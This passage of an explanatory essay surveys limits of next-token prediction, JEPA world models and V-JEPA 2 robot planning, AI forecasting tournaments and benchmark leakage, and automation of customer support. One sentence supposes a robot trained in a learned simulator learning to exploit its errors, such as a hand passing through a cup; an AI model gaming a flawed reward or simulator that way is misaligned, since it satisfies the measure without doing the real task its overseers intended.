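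The ability to recover from errors matters even more. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each token, but once wrong, it has a 5% chance per token of noticing and getting back on track. Over a long text, it will be on track about 83% of the time (5/6). Models that reason in writing before they answer can recover this way, since only the final answer has to be right. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that such a model can write down a wrong answer and then correct it, so the chance of error can fall as the text gets longer.

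A checker also reduces the number of tokens a model needs. With a 1% error rate per token, a model would need about 23,000 full attempts on average, or 23 million tokens, to write a flawless 1,000-token proof. If a proof checker tests each block of 100 tokens and the model rewrites only the blocks that fail, it needs about 2,700 tokens on average. Miranda proposes using such a checker to measure which formula real systems follow, but reports no measurements yet.

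Current systems already do much better than the formula seemed to allow. If errors were independent and permanent, a model would need an error rate below 7 in a million per token to get a 100,000-token piece of work right half the time. Language models now write research proofs that pass formal checkers. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* says that they complete many long, complicated tasks without supervision, but that they often aren't reliable on tasks with many steps. So errors do accumulate, but checking can reduce them. The argument holds up better in the physical world, where some errors, such as a robot dropping a glass, can't be undone.

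### When the training itself is at fault

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, think the compounding argument misses a deeper problem. The argument assumes that the model has learned to predict each token well and makes mistakes only when it generates text. They show a simple task on which training never produces a good predictor.

The model gets a shuffled list of one-way links, such as 4→9, 62→30, 17→4 and 17→62, and has to find a path from 17 to 9. The answer is 17, 4, 9. Several paths leave the start and never meet again, and only one reaches the goal.

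During training, the network is given the correct answer so far. After "17, 4", it can find the 9 by looking up which link starts with 4, without using the goal. It can find every later step the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language. Only the first step after the start requires planning, and that step is very hard to learn on its own. If the right method chains together five operations and the network has ten candidates for each, there are 100,000 combinations, and a combination with one wrong operation does no better than one with five.

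The networks trained on 200,000 puzzles until they solved all of them. On new puzzles of the same shape, they chose the first step at random, so with five paths they were right about 20% of the time. When the researchers started them on a wrong path, they almost always followed it to the end.

The same networks could learn the task when the answer was written backwards, because only one link leads into the goal and each backward step is a simple lookup. Current systems may avoid the trap in this way, since a model that can write the path backwards as rough work and then reverse it never has to make a hard prediction. Human text usually leaves out the rough work, but reinforcement learning rewards a model for any rough work that leads to the right answer.

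Changing the prediction task can also help. When the correct answer was hidden during training, so that networks had to predict all of it from the list of links, they solved some of the easier graphs, though in most cases they couldn't learn even the training puzzles. In *Looking beyond the next token* (2025), models solved longer versions of the puzzle when the training text included an early hint about a later point on the path.

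### Predicting a summary

In 2022, LeCun proposed an alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). It is supposed to find, by itself, descriptions that leave out what it can't predict. Physicists use such a description when they predict the pressure of a gas from its volume and temperature without knowing where any molecule is.

One network, the encoder, turns part of a video into lists of numbers. A second, the predictor, takes the encoding of the visible part and predicts the encoding of a hidden part. The loss is the distance between the predicted encoding and the real one. If a video shows a ball and some leaves, and the encoder keeps information about the ball but drops information about the leaves, the predictor doesn't have to predict the leaves.

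A JEPA model produces its own prediction targets by encoding the video, which creates a risk that next-token prediction avoids because its target is the actual next token. If the encoder turned every video into the same numbers, prediction would be perfect, but the encodings would contain no information about the video. LeCun calls this collapse. The usual remedy is to compute the targets with a slowly changing copy of the encoder, which training can't adjust directly to make prediction easier. A low loss in a JEPA model therefore means little until someone tests what the encodings are good for, whereas a low loss in a language model is good evidence that it predicts text well.

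### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

Assran, Bardes and colleagues, including LeCun, ran that test at Meta in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They trained an encoder with a billion parameters on more than a million hours of video, mostly from YouTube. The encoder could then recognise and anticipate actions. In films of people cooking, one second before an action began, its five best guesses included the correct action 39.7% of the time, averaged over types of action. The best earlier system, built on a language model with 8 billion parameters, scored 27.6%.

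Video alone doesn't show a network what its own actions would do, so the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, including failed attempts. It learned to predict the encoding of the next frame from that of the current frame and the movement of the robot's gripper.

The robot gets a picture of the goal. The system tries out hundreds of possible movements in the predictor, picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the encoding of the goal picture, makes that movement, then looks again and repeats the process. Like AIXI, it combines a predictor with a search. The researchers compared it with Octo, a model that learns to copy recorded robot movements, and with Cosmos, which they also retrained on robot recordings and used for planning. They tested the arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data, with ten trials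 per task in each, but ran the Cosmos comparison in only one.

| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2, both labs | Cosmos, one lab | V-JEPA 2, same lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

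With ten trials, a score of 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 45% to 97%, but the gaps in the cup results are too large to be luck. The comparison with Octo is the most relevant to whether machines need more than imitation. Octo was first trained on over a million recorded robot movements, then on the full set of recordings of which V-JEPA 2 used only part. Octo copied what robots had done, and it did much worse than V-JEPA 2, which predicted the consequences of possible actions and chose among them.

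But in the comparison with Cosmos, both systems planned only one movement ahead, at most about 13 centimetres. For picking up and placing, people supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, which probably explains why the robot did better with the box there than in simple grasping. Someone also had to try several camera positions before one worked. Assran and colleagues report that predictions get worse the further ahead they go, because each one builds on the last. Errors therefore compound in JEPA too, and the robot handles this much as a language model with a checker does, by comparing its plan with reality after every step.

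### What AMI has shown

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) in Paris. In March 2026 it raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. In June it had about a dozen staff and no product, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). In September Michael Rabbat, its vice president for world models, who had worked on V-JEPA 2, said it was still in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

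In December 2025, LeCun and several engineers who later joined AMI published VL-JEPA, which handles pictures and language. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* reports that with 1.6 billion parameters it matched the best 2-billion-parameter models on visual tasks and needed almost three times fewer decoding operations. This is a gain in efficiency rather than a new ability. LeCun's circle released two preprints in May 2026. According to Tech Times, one contained a formal proof about JEPA and the other found that current world models are brittle. LeCun's criticism of language models has now been tested a good deal, but the evidence for his alternative still comes mostly from experiments in which a robot arm moves cups and boxes.

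### Video generators and simulators

Other companies still generate pictures. AP's *All the world’s a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building ‘physical AI’* (2026) quotes World Labs founder Fei-Fei Li as saying that world models learn how light falls on a surface and how objects respond to force. World Labs' Marble creates environments that a user can explore, which could be used in games, film effects and robotics. LeCun uses "world model" more narrowly, to mean something that lets a system predict the consequences of its own actions.

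A video generator that has mostly seen umbrellas opened in the rain has little evidence about whether opening an umbrella affects the weather. An interactive simulator takes actions as input, so it can learn their effects if its training data include enough varied actions. Some physical facts don't show in pictures, such as whether a box is full or empty, which may not be clear until someone pushes it.

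Cosmos is a useful test because researchers turned it from a video generator into a simulator by retraining it on robot actions. A robot planning with Cosmos moved its gripper to the right place in eight of ten trials, so the model had learned how the arm moves. The robot never grasped the cup, which depends on exactly where the fingers touch the rim. This failure may be partly due to a limited search, because generating video is slow. Planning each movement took four minutes with Cosmos, which compared only 80 candidates per round, and 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2, which compared 800. At that speed, a robot using Cosmos would take over an hour to move one cup. The result shows that pixel prediction is a slow way to plan with one graphics processor, but it is weaker evidence about how well the generator models physics.

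Learning from a simulator has worked very well in games. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, point to DeepMind's MuZero, which learned its own model of how each game works, used it to plan, and played board games and video games better than people. They note that MuZero and other successful systems predict an internal state, as JEPA does, rather than raw pixels. But MuZero's model only had to be accurate for the game that produced its training data, and MuZero could play millions more rounds to correct its mistakes.

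A robot trained for rewards in a learned simulator may learn to rely on the simulator's errors, such as a hand passing through a cup. Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million real miles and billions of simulated ones, Transformer reports, and it now carries passengers. It still makes strange mistakes, and it needed far more practice than a teenager does. Its record doesn't show how much the simulated miles helped, because the real miles would have improved it anyway.

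### Brown's and Dubois's replies

In the debate with LeCun, the Google DeepMind physicist Adam Brown compared next-token prediction to evolution, in which a simple rule applied on a huge scale produces complicated results. He pointed out that language models solve Olympiad problems that weren't in their training data, and he saw no sign that progress was levelling off.

The mathematical results of 2026 support him on that point. They don't address LeCun's point about cups and dinner tables, because proofs consist of symbols rather than physical objects. LeCun can also accept the results, since he says in *Learning Abstractions* that systems which generate many candidates and select the best are "no longer pure LLMs". That description is fair, but it narrows his claim. If pure language models can't plan but the systems that companies sell aren't pure, his argument gives little reason to expect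 those systems to fail at planning, at least where they can check their work.

Dubois (2026) argues in *From Tokens to States* that a language model is a very restricted world model, not a separate kind of system. A world model has a set of states, a set of actions and a rule for how actions change states. For a language model, Dubois treats the text so far as the state and writing one more token as the action. The rule is that the token is added to the end of the text.

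This definition works, but it is too easy to satisfy. Adding a token to a text requires no knowledge of anything, and random typing would also meet the definition. Dubois's more substantial argument is that language models represent the world internally, as Othello-GPT represents the board. The networks trained on taxi routes and orbits show how unreliable such representations can be.

Dubois's other idea is more useful. Researchers have already tried several steps between predicting the next token and JEPA, such as predicting several tokens at once or predicting a summary of the text to come. Teoh and colleagues, for example, train a language model on ordinary text and also make it predict its own next internal state, given the next token. They prove that if it learns both tasks perfectly, its current state must contain everything in the past that matters for the future, and they report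 gains in planning and reasoning. If the results hold up at scale, developers could adopt much of LeCun's idea without giving up text.

Dubois thinks the last step is the difficult one, because a model needs recordings of physical actions to learn to predict their results. Dubois estimates that about 10^9 such examples exist, compared with 10^13 tokens of text. V-JEPA 2 makes this shortage look less serious, since it learned most of what it needed from passive video and then used under 62 hours of robot recordings. That was enough for a robot arm working with a cup and a box on a table, but nobody knows how many hours a robot would need to work in a kitchen.

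## Forecasting world events

A robot that reaches for a cup finds out within seconds whether its prediction was right. People who forecast elections, wars or oil prices wait weeks or months, but events also show whether they were right. A language model asked whether a government will fall by June can't copy the answer from its training text, because the answer doesn't exist yet. Scoring forecasts on precise questions is also a cleaner test than measuring a model's surprise at accounts of later events, as talkie's developers did, because unfamiliar words don't affect the score.

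Copying can also help a model forecast, because prediction markets publish prices that work as forecasts and good forecasters have written a lot about their methods.

### The Brier score

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always forecasts 0.5 gets 0.25.

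Suppose an event really has a 70% chance. A forecast of q then has an expected score of

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q²

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21, and a forecast of 90% has an expected score of 0.25. Lower scores are better, so exaggerating makes the score worse. As with the loss in next-token prediction, the best policy is to give the true probability. Even a perfect forecaster can't average below 0.21 on questions like this one, so a Brier score means little unless we know how hard the questions were.

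The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* converts the Brier score to a Brier Index, (1 − √Brier) × 100. Always forecasting 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect forecasts give 100.

### ForecastBench

The institute runs ForecastBench, a set of questions about the probabilities of future events. Each round has 500 questions, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026). Half come from forecasting sites and prediction markets such as Metaculus and Polymarket. Software generates the other half from data series on topics such as share prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts.

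In July 2024, 39 superforecasters, people with the best past forecasting records, answered a set of questions as a human baseline. They clearly beat every model then available, and the median member of the public also beat the models. By October 2025, the public had dropped from 2nd to 22nd place, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* The best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). The institute projected that models would match the superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

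In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for news on each, and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first to rank above the superforecasters on the market questions. But a test for a difference in accuracy between them gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data are consistent with equal accuracy and don't show which is better.

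Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that the comparison sets improving machines against a human record from 2024. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment adds that the newer models and the superforecasters have not answered any of the same questions (Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*). The institute adjusts for question difficulty but accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

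A second problem is that forecasters see the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due. Dominus calculated that anyone who submitted this price unchanged would get a Brier Index of about 70.9 on the market questions. Of the 527 entries tested, 442 did significantly worse. The institute's own simple models, which had no access to news, scored about 51.5 without the price, barely better than always forecasting 50%. With the price they scored 68.1, still lower than if they had submitted it unchanged. So nearly all of the simple models' skill on these questions came from a price set mostly by human traders.

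The superforecasters, who also saw the market price, scored 75.6, and Cassi's system scored 76.6. No entry clearly beats the price after a correction for testing 527 entries at once. The superforecasters and Cassi's system do beat it when judged separately, which Dominus considers fair because other people had singled them out before the analysis. The best system therefore seems to add some information to the market price, though the evidence is weak.

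### Tournaments on Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus compares bots and people on the same questions at the same time. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them, and the bots couldn't see their forecasts. Metaculus used the remaining questions to pick the ten best bots, then combined those bots' forecasts into one team forecast and the professionals' forecasts into another.

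On a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score compares the probabilities the bots and the Pros gave to what happened. It is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the Pros'. A score of −20 means the bots' probability was typically about 18% lower than the Pros'. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the scores so far.

| Season | Bot team against Pros | Statistically clear win for Pros |
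|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The gap has almost closed, but individual Pros still do well. In spring, nine of the ten beat every bot. In summer, four did.

Bots have done better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. On September 5, 2026, an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours on the bot and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million in total. But the human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best, and luck matters a lot over one season, so the Pro comparison is better evidence.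 It suggests that the best bots and professional forecasters are now about equally accurate.

### What developers add to the model

Metaculus's own bots are simple. Each one gets the question, a summary of recent news and a prompt containing standard advice for human forecasters. The advice is to consider the time left, what happens if nothing changes, and one scenario for each outcome, and to remember that the world usually changes slowly.

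*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 Metaculus analyses, found that until mid-2025 the choice of model mattered most, and simple bots built on the newest models placed in the top five. By autumn 2025 nearly everyone used such models, and the software around them began to matter. The five best elaborate bots beat simple versions by 5 to 11 points per question. Since simple bots were improving by about 0.9 points a month, the extra software gave an advantage equal to roughly six to twelve months of progress in the models.

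News search makes the largest difference to forecasting accuracy. In one live test, a system's Brier score, a measure of error, was 3.6 times as high when it couldn't search. The choice of search service matters much less. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that eleven bots using the same model with different search tools had similar scores.

Averaging forecasts also improves the Brier score, where lower is better. Suppose two models give 0.6 and 0.9 to an event that happens. Their scores are 0.16 and 0.01, an average of 0.085. Their average forecast, 0.75, scores 0.0625. The gain always equals the variance of the forecasts, so averaging helps most when models of similar skill disagree. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weak bots undoes the gain. In summer, the ten best bots scored −0.26 as a team,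 while all 274 together scored −12.08.

A smaller gain comes from recalibration. If events that a bot gives a 70% chance happen 80% of the time, a formula fitted to its past forecasts can move its new ones further from 50%. This lowered the Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions.

Developers can also train the model on questions whose outcomes are known, rewarding each forecast according to its score. With a reward based on the Brier score, the model does best on average by giving the true probability, which is not true of a simple right-or-wrong reward. The model then learns from what happened instead of from what people wrote about it, which answers part of Richard Sutton's objection to imitation.

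The startup Mantic trained an open model with 120 billion parameters this way. Its score on past Metaculus questions rose from 38.6 to 45.8 (higher is better), level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Another model with 32 billion parameters, also trained this way, had a Brier score of 0.179 (lower is better), compared with 0.211 for a model with 235 billion parameters that had not had this training. None of the trained open models reviewed in *AI forecasting in 2026* beat the best closed models of its time, and nobody seems to have published what this training does for a frontier model. The measured gains come from different tests and overlap, so they can't be added up.

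### Leaked answers

Developers like to test systems on past events because they don't have to wait for the results, but the system may have access to the answer, for example through its training data. Telling a model to ignore that information doesn't work well. One study in the synthesis found a 52% gap in Brier scores between models told to ignore the outcome and models that had no information about it.

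Search is another source of leaks, because websites update old pages and search engines get dates wrong. In 2024, a group reported that its system beat the Metaculus crowd on 177 past questions, by 0.0934 to 0.0952. The result didn't hold up on other questions, and leaks through search may have been part of the reason.

Even a small leak of answers can produce a narrow win. A system called AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, against 0.111 for superforecasters (lower is better). If its score without leaks were also 0.111, knowing the answers to only 2.7% of the questions would bring it to 0.108. Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results, but the share of affected questions could be higher because a forecaster reads many results per question.

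FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, points out that a model trained closer to the date of the questions has an advantage even if it has never seen the outcomes, because it knows the recent news better and so searches better. ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments avoid all of these problems by asking about the future.

### Alexander's test

In July 2026, Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the best bots and the best human forecasters were too close to tell apart. He thought the bots might be slightly better in finance and the humans slightly better elsewhere. He also met a founder whose AI had turned $35 into about $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi. Such profits are weaker evidence than tournament results, because a bot can search hundreds of small markets for mistakes faster than any person, and people who lost money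 are less likely to talk about it.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, because most of the remaining error is due to chance. Alexander proposed their prediction as a test of whether AI stops near the human level in other skills too. He expects to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

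He put the best bots at about 31 on a Metaculus scale and the Pros at about 36. If the bots kept gaining 0.9 points a month, they would reach about 42 in July 2027 and 53 in July 2028. But human forecasters also use AI, so the human score may rise too.

Daniel Reeves replied in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* that most events people want to predict are about as chaotic as next month's weather. He and his colleagues had studied sports results and film revenues and found that prediction markets were only slightly better than very simple statistical models. He gives Alexander about a 15% chance of being right that AI forecasters will soon be wildly superhuman (AGI Friday). But Reeves expects AI to far surpass people at most other things, so he thinks forecasting is the wrong test of intelligence, just as a children's game of pure luck would be, because nobody can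 become superhuman at it.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander argues that sports leagues deliberately keep their games hard to predict. In Reeves's sports data, good forecasts beat a constant guess of 50% by only 0.04 Brier points, while the Pros on Metaculus beat it by 0.13. Two of Alexander's rough estimates put the limit for AI at 56 and 65 on the Metaculus scale, where a perfect score is 100. He gives 70–30 odds that bots will go far beyond humans. The comparison with sports shows that world events are more predictable than football games, but not how much better than the best humans a forecaster could do.

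### What success would show

If forecasting bots level off near the human level, it will be hard to tell whether training on human text limited them to human skill or chance prevents any forecaster from doing better. Nobody knows the true probability of a one-off event, so nobody can calculate the best possible score. Reeves is right that a plateau would be weak evidence about other abilities.

A large and lasting lead over the best humans would be much more informative. The bots couldn't have copied the answers from anyone, and the questions cover so many subjects that skill in one field wouldn't be enough. But some of the lead might come from diligence. The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI company Preseen, writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question,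 Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Whether a system wins through diligence or insight matters for the claim that prediction produces understanding its human sources lacked, though not under a practical definition of general intelligence. A contest in which people and bots worked from the same research would help to separate diligence from insight.

The tournaments also test only a narrow kind of question, written by someone else, with clear criteria and an answer within months. Hatch says that in areas like geopolitics, finding the right question is often half the work. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, Alexander says that AI now equals or beats top humans on ordinary forecasting questions but is unproven on several other kinds, including questions about AI progress itself. Both human and AI forecasters have been too cautious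 about AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a list of famous open problems in mathematics, within the year. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Forecasting from how often something has happened before works well for most questions but badly when the pace is changing.

Accurate forecasts can also mislead about the effect of a decision. Suppose voters turn to the opposition when the economy is bad, and the economy stays bad for a year whoever wins. An accurate forecaster would then give a bad economy next year a higher probability if the opposition wins, though the victory causes nothing. Predictions from patients' notes have the same problem when doctors give a drug only to the sickest. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did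 significantly worse on "if this happens, what then?" questions than on ordinary ones. It is now using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, to study causal questions, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

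## Customer support: a job learned from its own records

Forecasters predict events that nobody has recorded yet. Many jobs give a model more to learn from, because companies keep records of how their workers handled thousands of similar cases. Customer support is the clearest example, because the company stores both the questions customers type and the answers agents type back.

The argument for automating customer support doesn't assume that the model has general intelligence. Suppose a support agent's reply depends on a few inputs, such as the customer's message, the account and the company's rules, and the company has a large enough record of inputs and replies. A model trained on that record could then predict the reply and send it, and the customer would get the same service. The model wouldn't need to be able to learn a new board game, find a law of physics or outdo the people it learned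 from.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the real dispute is about which jobs satisfy them.

### Four meanings of "predictable"

People who call a job predictable may mean that it is repetitive, well recorded, checkable or stable over time. A job can have one of these properties and lack another.

Support work is very repetitive. At the software company studied in *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024), two topics (payroll and taxes, and account access) made up half of all chats, and 16 made up over 90%. Cleaning offices is repetitive too, but unlike support chats, it leaves almost no record of what the worker saw and did.

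A useful record also has to include the information the worker relied on. Suppose a support agent always phones the warehouse before promising a delivery date, but the chat log doesn't show the calls. A model trained on the log will learn to promise dates without checking them. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017) warn in *What can machine learning do?* that models miss patterns that depend on variables they can't observe.

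Some well-recorded work is hard to check. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell mention psychiatric diagnoses and hiring decisions, where the right answer is difficult to establish even afterwards. Customer support can be partly checked, because a company can see whether a customer comes back with the same problem. Many companies also ask customers for a rating. Alibaba's marketplace Taobao does so after every chat, according to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026).

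Whether a model can do better than the people it learned from depends largely on whether its training is checked against actual results. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell expect a system that learns by watching a team to be limited by the team's skill, although it may beat each member by combining what they know. Programs that learned to diagnose skin cancer from later biopsy results instead of doctors' opinions became more accurate than doctors.

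Stability matters because a record describes the past. After a change in tax law, a model trained on last year's chats will give last year's answer. Retraining can fix this if new examples arrive quickly enough. Spam filters keep up with spammers because new emails arrive faster than spammers change their methods.

### Routine tasks and skills people can't explain

Economists used to ask whether a task was routine, meaning that a programmer could write down the rules for it. Much skilled work isn't routine because, as the philosopher Michael Polanyi observed, "we know more than we can tell". People can recognise a face, for example, without being able to explain how. In the 1980s, developers tried to get around this by interviewing experts and turning their answers into hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. *The Economics of Generative AI* (Brynjolfsson and Li, 2024) reports that these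 systems had limited commercial success. Computers mostly took over clerical and factory work, while demand for janitors and doctors held up.

A model that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to state the rules. A good support agent may be unable to explain when to stop asking questions and suggest a fix, but the agent's chats show when they did. Calming an angry customer was never routine in the old sense, but it may be quite predictable from a million transcripts. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell saw this in 2017, when they listed some kinds of sales and customer contact as a good fit for machine learning. They also thought tasks requiring long chains of reasoning were a bad fit, which is no longer true of systems that prove theorems, but their points about data, feedback and change have held up better.

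### Prediction, judgement and action

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, split a decision into prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means using existing data to fill in missing information, and judgement means weighing how good or bad each outcome would be. A person or a machine then has to act. Machine learning makes prediction cheaper, so it tends to hurt workers whose main skill is prediction and can help workers who use predictions to do other tasks.

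London taxi drivers are their example of the first group. Drivers used to study for two to four years to learn every address in the city and the shortest route between any two. They are as skilled as before, but the skill no longer sets them apart because navigation apps give this knowledge to anyone with a phone.

Brain surgeons are an example of the second group. A surgeon removing a tumour can't easily see where it ends. One company developed a pen-like device that predicts, with over 90% accuracy, whether a spot contains cancer cells. The surgeon still does the cutting and decides what to remove, which requires judging how much worse it is to leave cancer behind than to remove healthy tissue. If it is nine times as bad, it is better to cut wherever the probability of cancer is above 10%.

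But judgement can also leave a record. If surgeons usually cut above 10% and stop below it, a model could learn that unstated threshold from enough past operations. Agrawal and colleagues describe a version of this in driving, where a system learns to predict what a human driver would do. In an earlier paper, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb say that people exercise judgement where nobody can describe the goal well enough to code it. That protects workers less when a model can learn the goal from examples. So for language models, whether a step counts as prediction or judgement matters less than whether there are many records of people doing it.

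### A model trained on the best agents

Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied a company that sells business software to small firms. Its support agents, most of them in the Philippines, averaged about 40 minutes per chat. A supplier fine-tuned GPT-3 on the company's conversations, which were labelled with outcomes such as whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. In terms of the earlier example with 70% and 30% of writers, this shifts the mix the model learns to predict towards the best agents' habits.

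The tool suggested replies and links to technical documents, and agents could ignore them. On average they followed 38% of the suggestions.

The data cover 3 million chats by 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 received the tool, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. Only two people ran the training sessions, so agents on the same team started at different times. This let Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare how results changed for agents who had the tool and for agents who didn't yet have it.

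Agents with the tool solved 15% more problems per hour, an increase of 0.30 on a base of 1.97. They finished chats faster and handled more of them at once. The share of problems solved and customers' satisfaction hardly changed. Managers chose which agents got the tool first, and those agents were already better than average, but the comparison uses each agent's own earlier results. A pilot that gave the tool to about 25 randomly chosen agents showed similar gains.

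The least skilled fifth of agents solved 36% more problems per hour with the tool, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change in speed and did slightly lower-quality work. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it.

This is what one would expect if the model was passing on the best agents' methods, since those agents had little to learn from it. The text of the chats also fits this explanation. The similarity between weak and strong agents' messages rose from 0.55 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weak agents' writing changed more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this only suggestive, because the topics of the chats may have changed too. Software failures provide better evidence that agents had picked up a skill. When the tool stopped working, agents who had used it for several months still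 finished chats faster than they had before they got it.

The amount of data on a topic also mattered. The tool shortened chats by about 10% for the most common topics, 14% for moderately rare ones and 11% for the rarest. Agents already knew how to deal with the common problems, and the model had few examples of the rarest to learn from. The tool made no suggestion when it had too little data.

GPT-3 is very early by current standards, and in this study it only advised people. The company's products were also fairly stable. The study is good evidence that a model can learn a skill from records and spread it, but it doesn't show that a model can do the job alone, or do it better than the best agents.

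A newer experiment found a similar pattern with a bigger downside. Ni, Wang and colleagues (*Generative AI in Action*, 2026) randomly gave some of Alibaba's support agents an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Chats got shorter and ratings rose, but customers were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days. The weakest agents gained most. For the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and more customers came back. These agents used the suggestions less than others did, so Ni and colleagues think the tool disrupted how they handled several chats at once.

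### Systems that answer without a person

Many companies now let a model deal with customers directly. In the third quarter of 2026, Airbnb resolved about 40% of support issues without a human agent, up from one-third the quarter before, and its support cost per booking fell by more than 17%, according to The Straits Times' *Airbnb lifts annual revenue growth forecast on resilient global travel demand* (2026).

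These figures come from the companies, so they need care. *New 2026 Benchmark Maps AI Customer Service Performance Across Six Industries* (2026), a press release from the software seller Aissist.io, puts sellers' advertised resolution rates at 67% to 90% and the median across independent sources at about 41%. Some companies count as resolved every conversation that never reached a person, including those where the customer gave up, which can add 20 to 40 percentage points to the rate. Aissist.io has its own product to sell, but here it is criticising a practice in its own industry.

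*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (November 2026) addresses the problem that human agents' replies contain mistakes, which a model would copy. The developers trained a support agent with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method also used to train models on mathematics. Experts found at least one unhelpful question, action or piece of advice in 9.3% of the agent's conversations, compared with 25.9% in the control group. After launch, the agent handled 84% to 88% of the work automatically on an average day. In a separate check, 0.7% of conversation segments contained a critical error.

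AI agents come closer to matching human staff on some subjects than on others. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) compares five AI agents at a financial company with expert human staff, using a score based on how many customers would recommend the service. Four of the agents came within about 1 to 10 points of the humans. The fifth, which helps people with overdue loans, was 23.6 points behind.

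The payments company Klarna is the best-known case. OpenAI, which supplied the model, reported in 2024 that Klarna's assistant had handled two-thirds of support chats in its first month, did the work of 700 full-time agents and satisfied customers as well as human agents did. In 2025 Klarna started hiring support staff again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much focus on cost had lowered the quality of service, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire* (2026).

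Klarna kept the assistant for routine questions, though people often tell this story as a failure of AI. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said the assistant did the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million (CX Dive, 2025). Klarna's total staff fell from about 7,000 in 2022 to 3,000 in early 2026, and Siemiatkowski expects fewer than 2,000 by 2030 (Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*).

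Klarna's accounts are a partial check on these claims. Klarna (2026) reported spending $58 million on customer service and operations in the second quarter of 2026, up 14% from $51 million a year earlier. The value of purchases it handled rose 18%, so the cost per dollar of purchases fell by about 4%. The category covers more than support chats, and most of the savings may have come before 2025, so this doesn't contradict Siemiatkowski, but it suggests that savings were no longer growing quickly.

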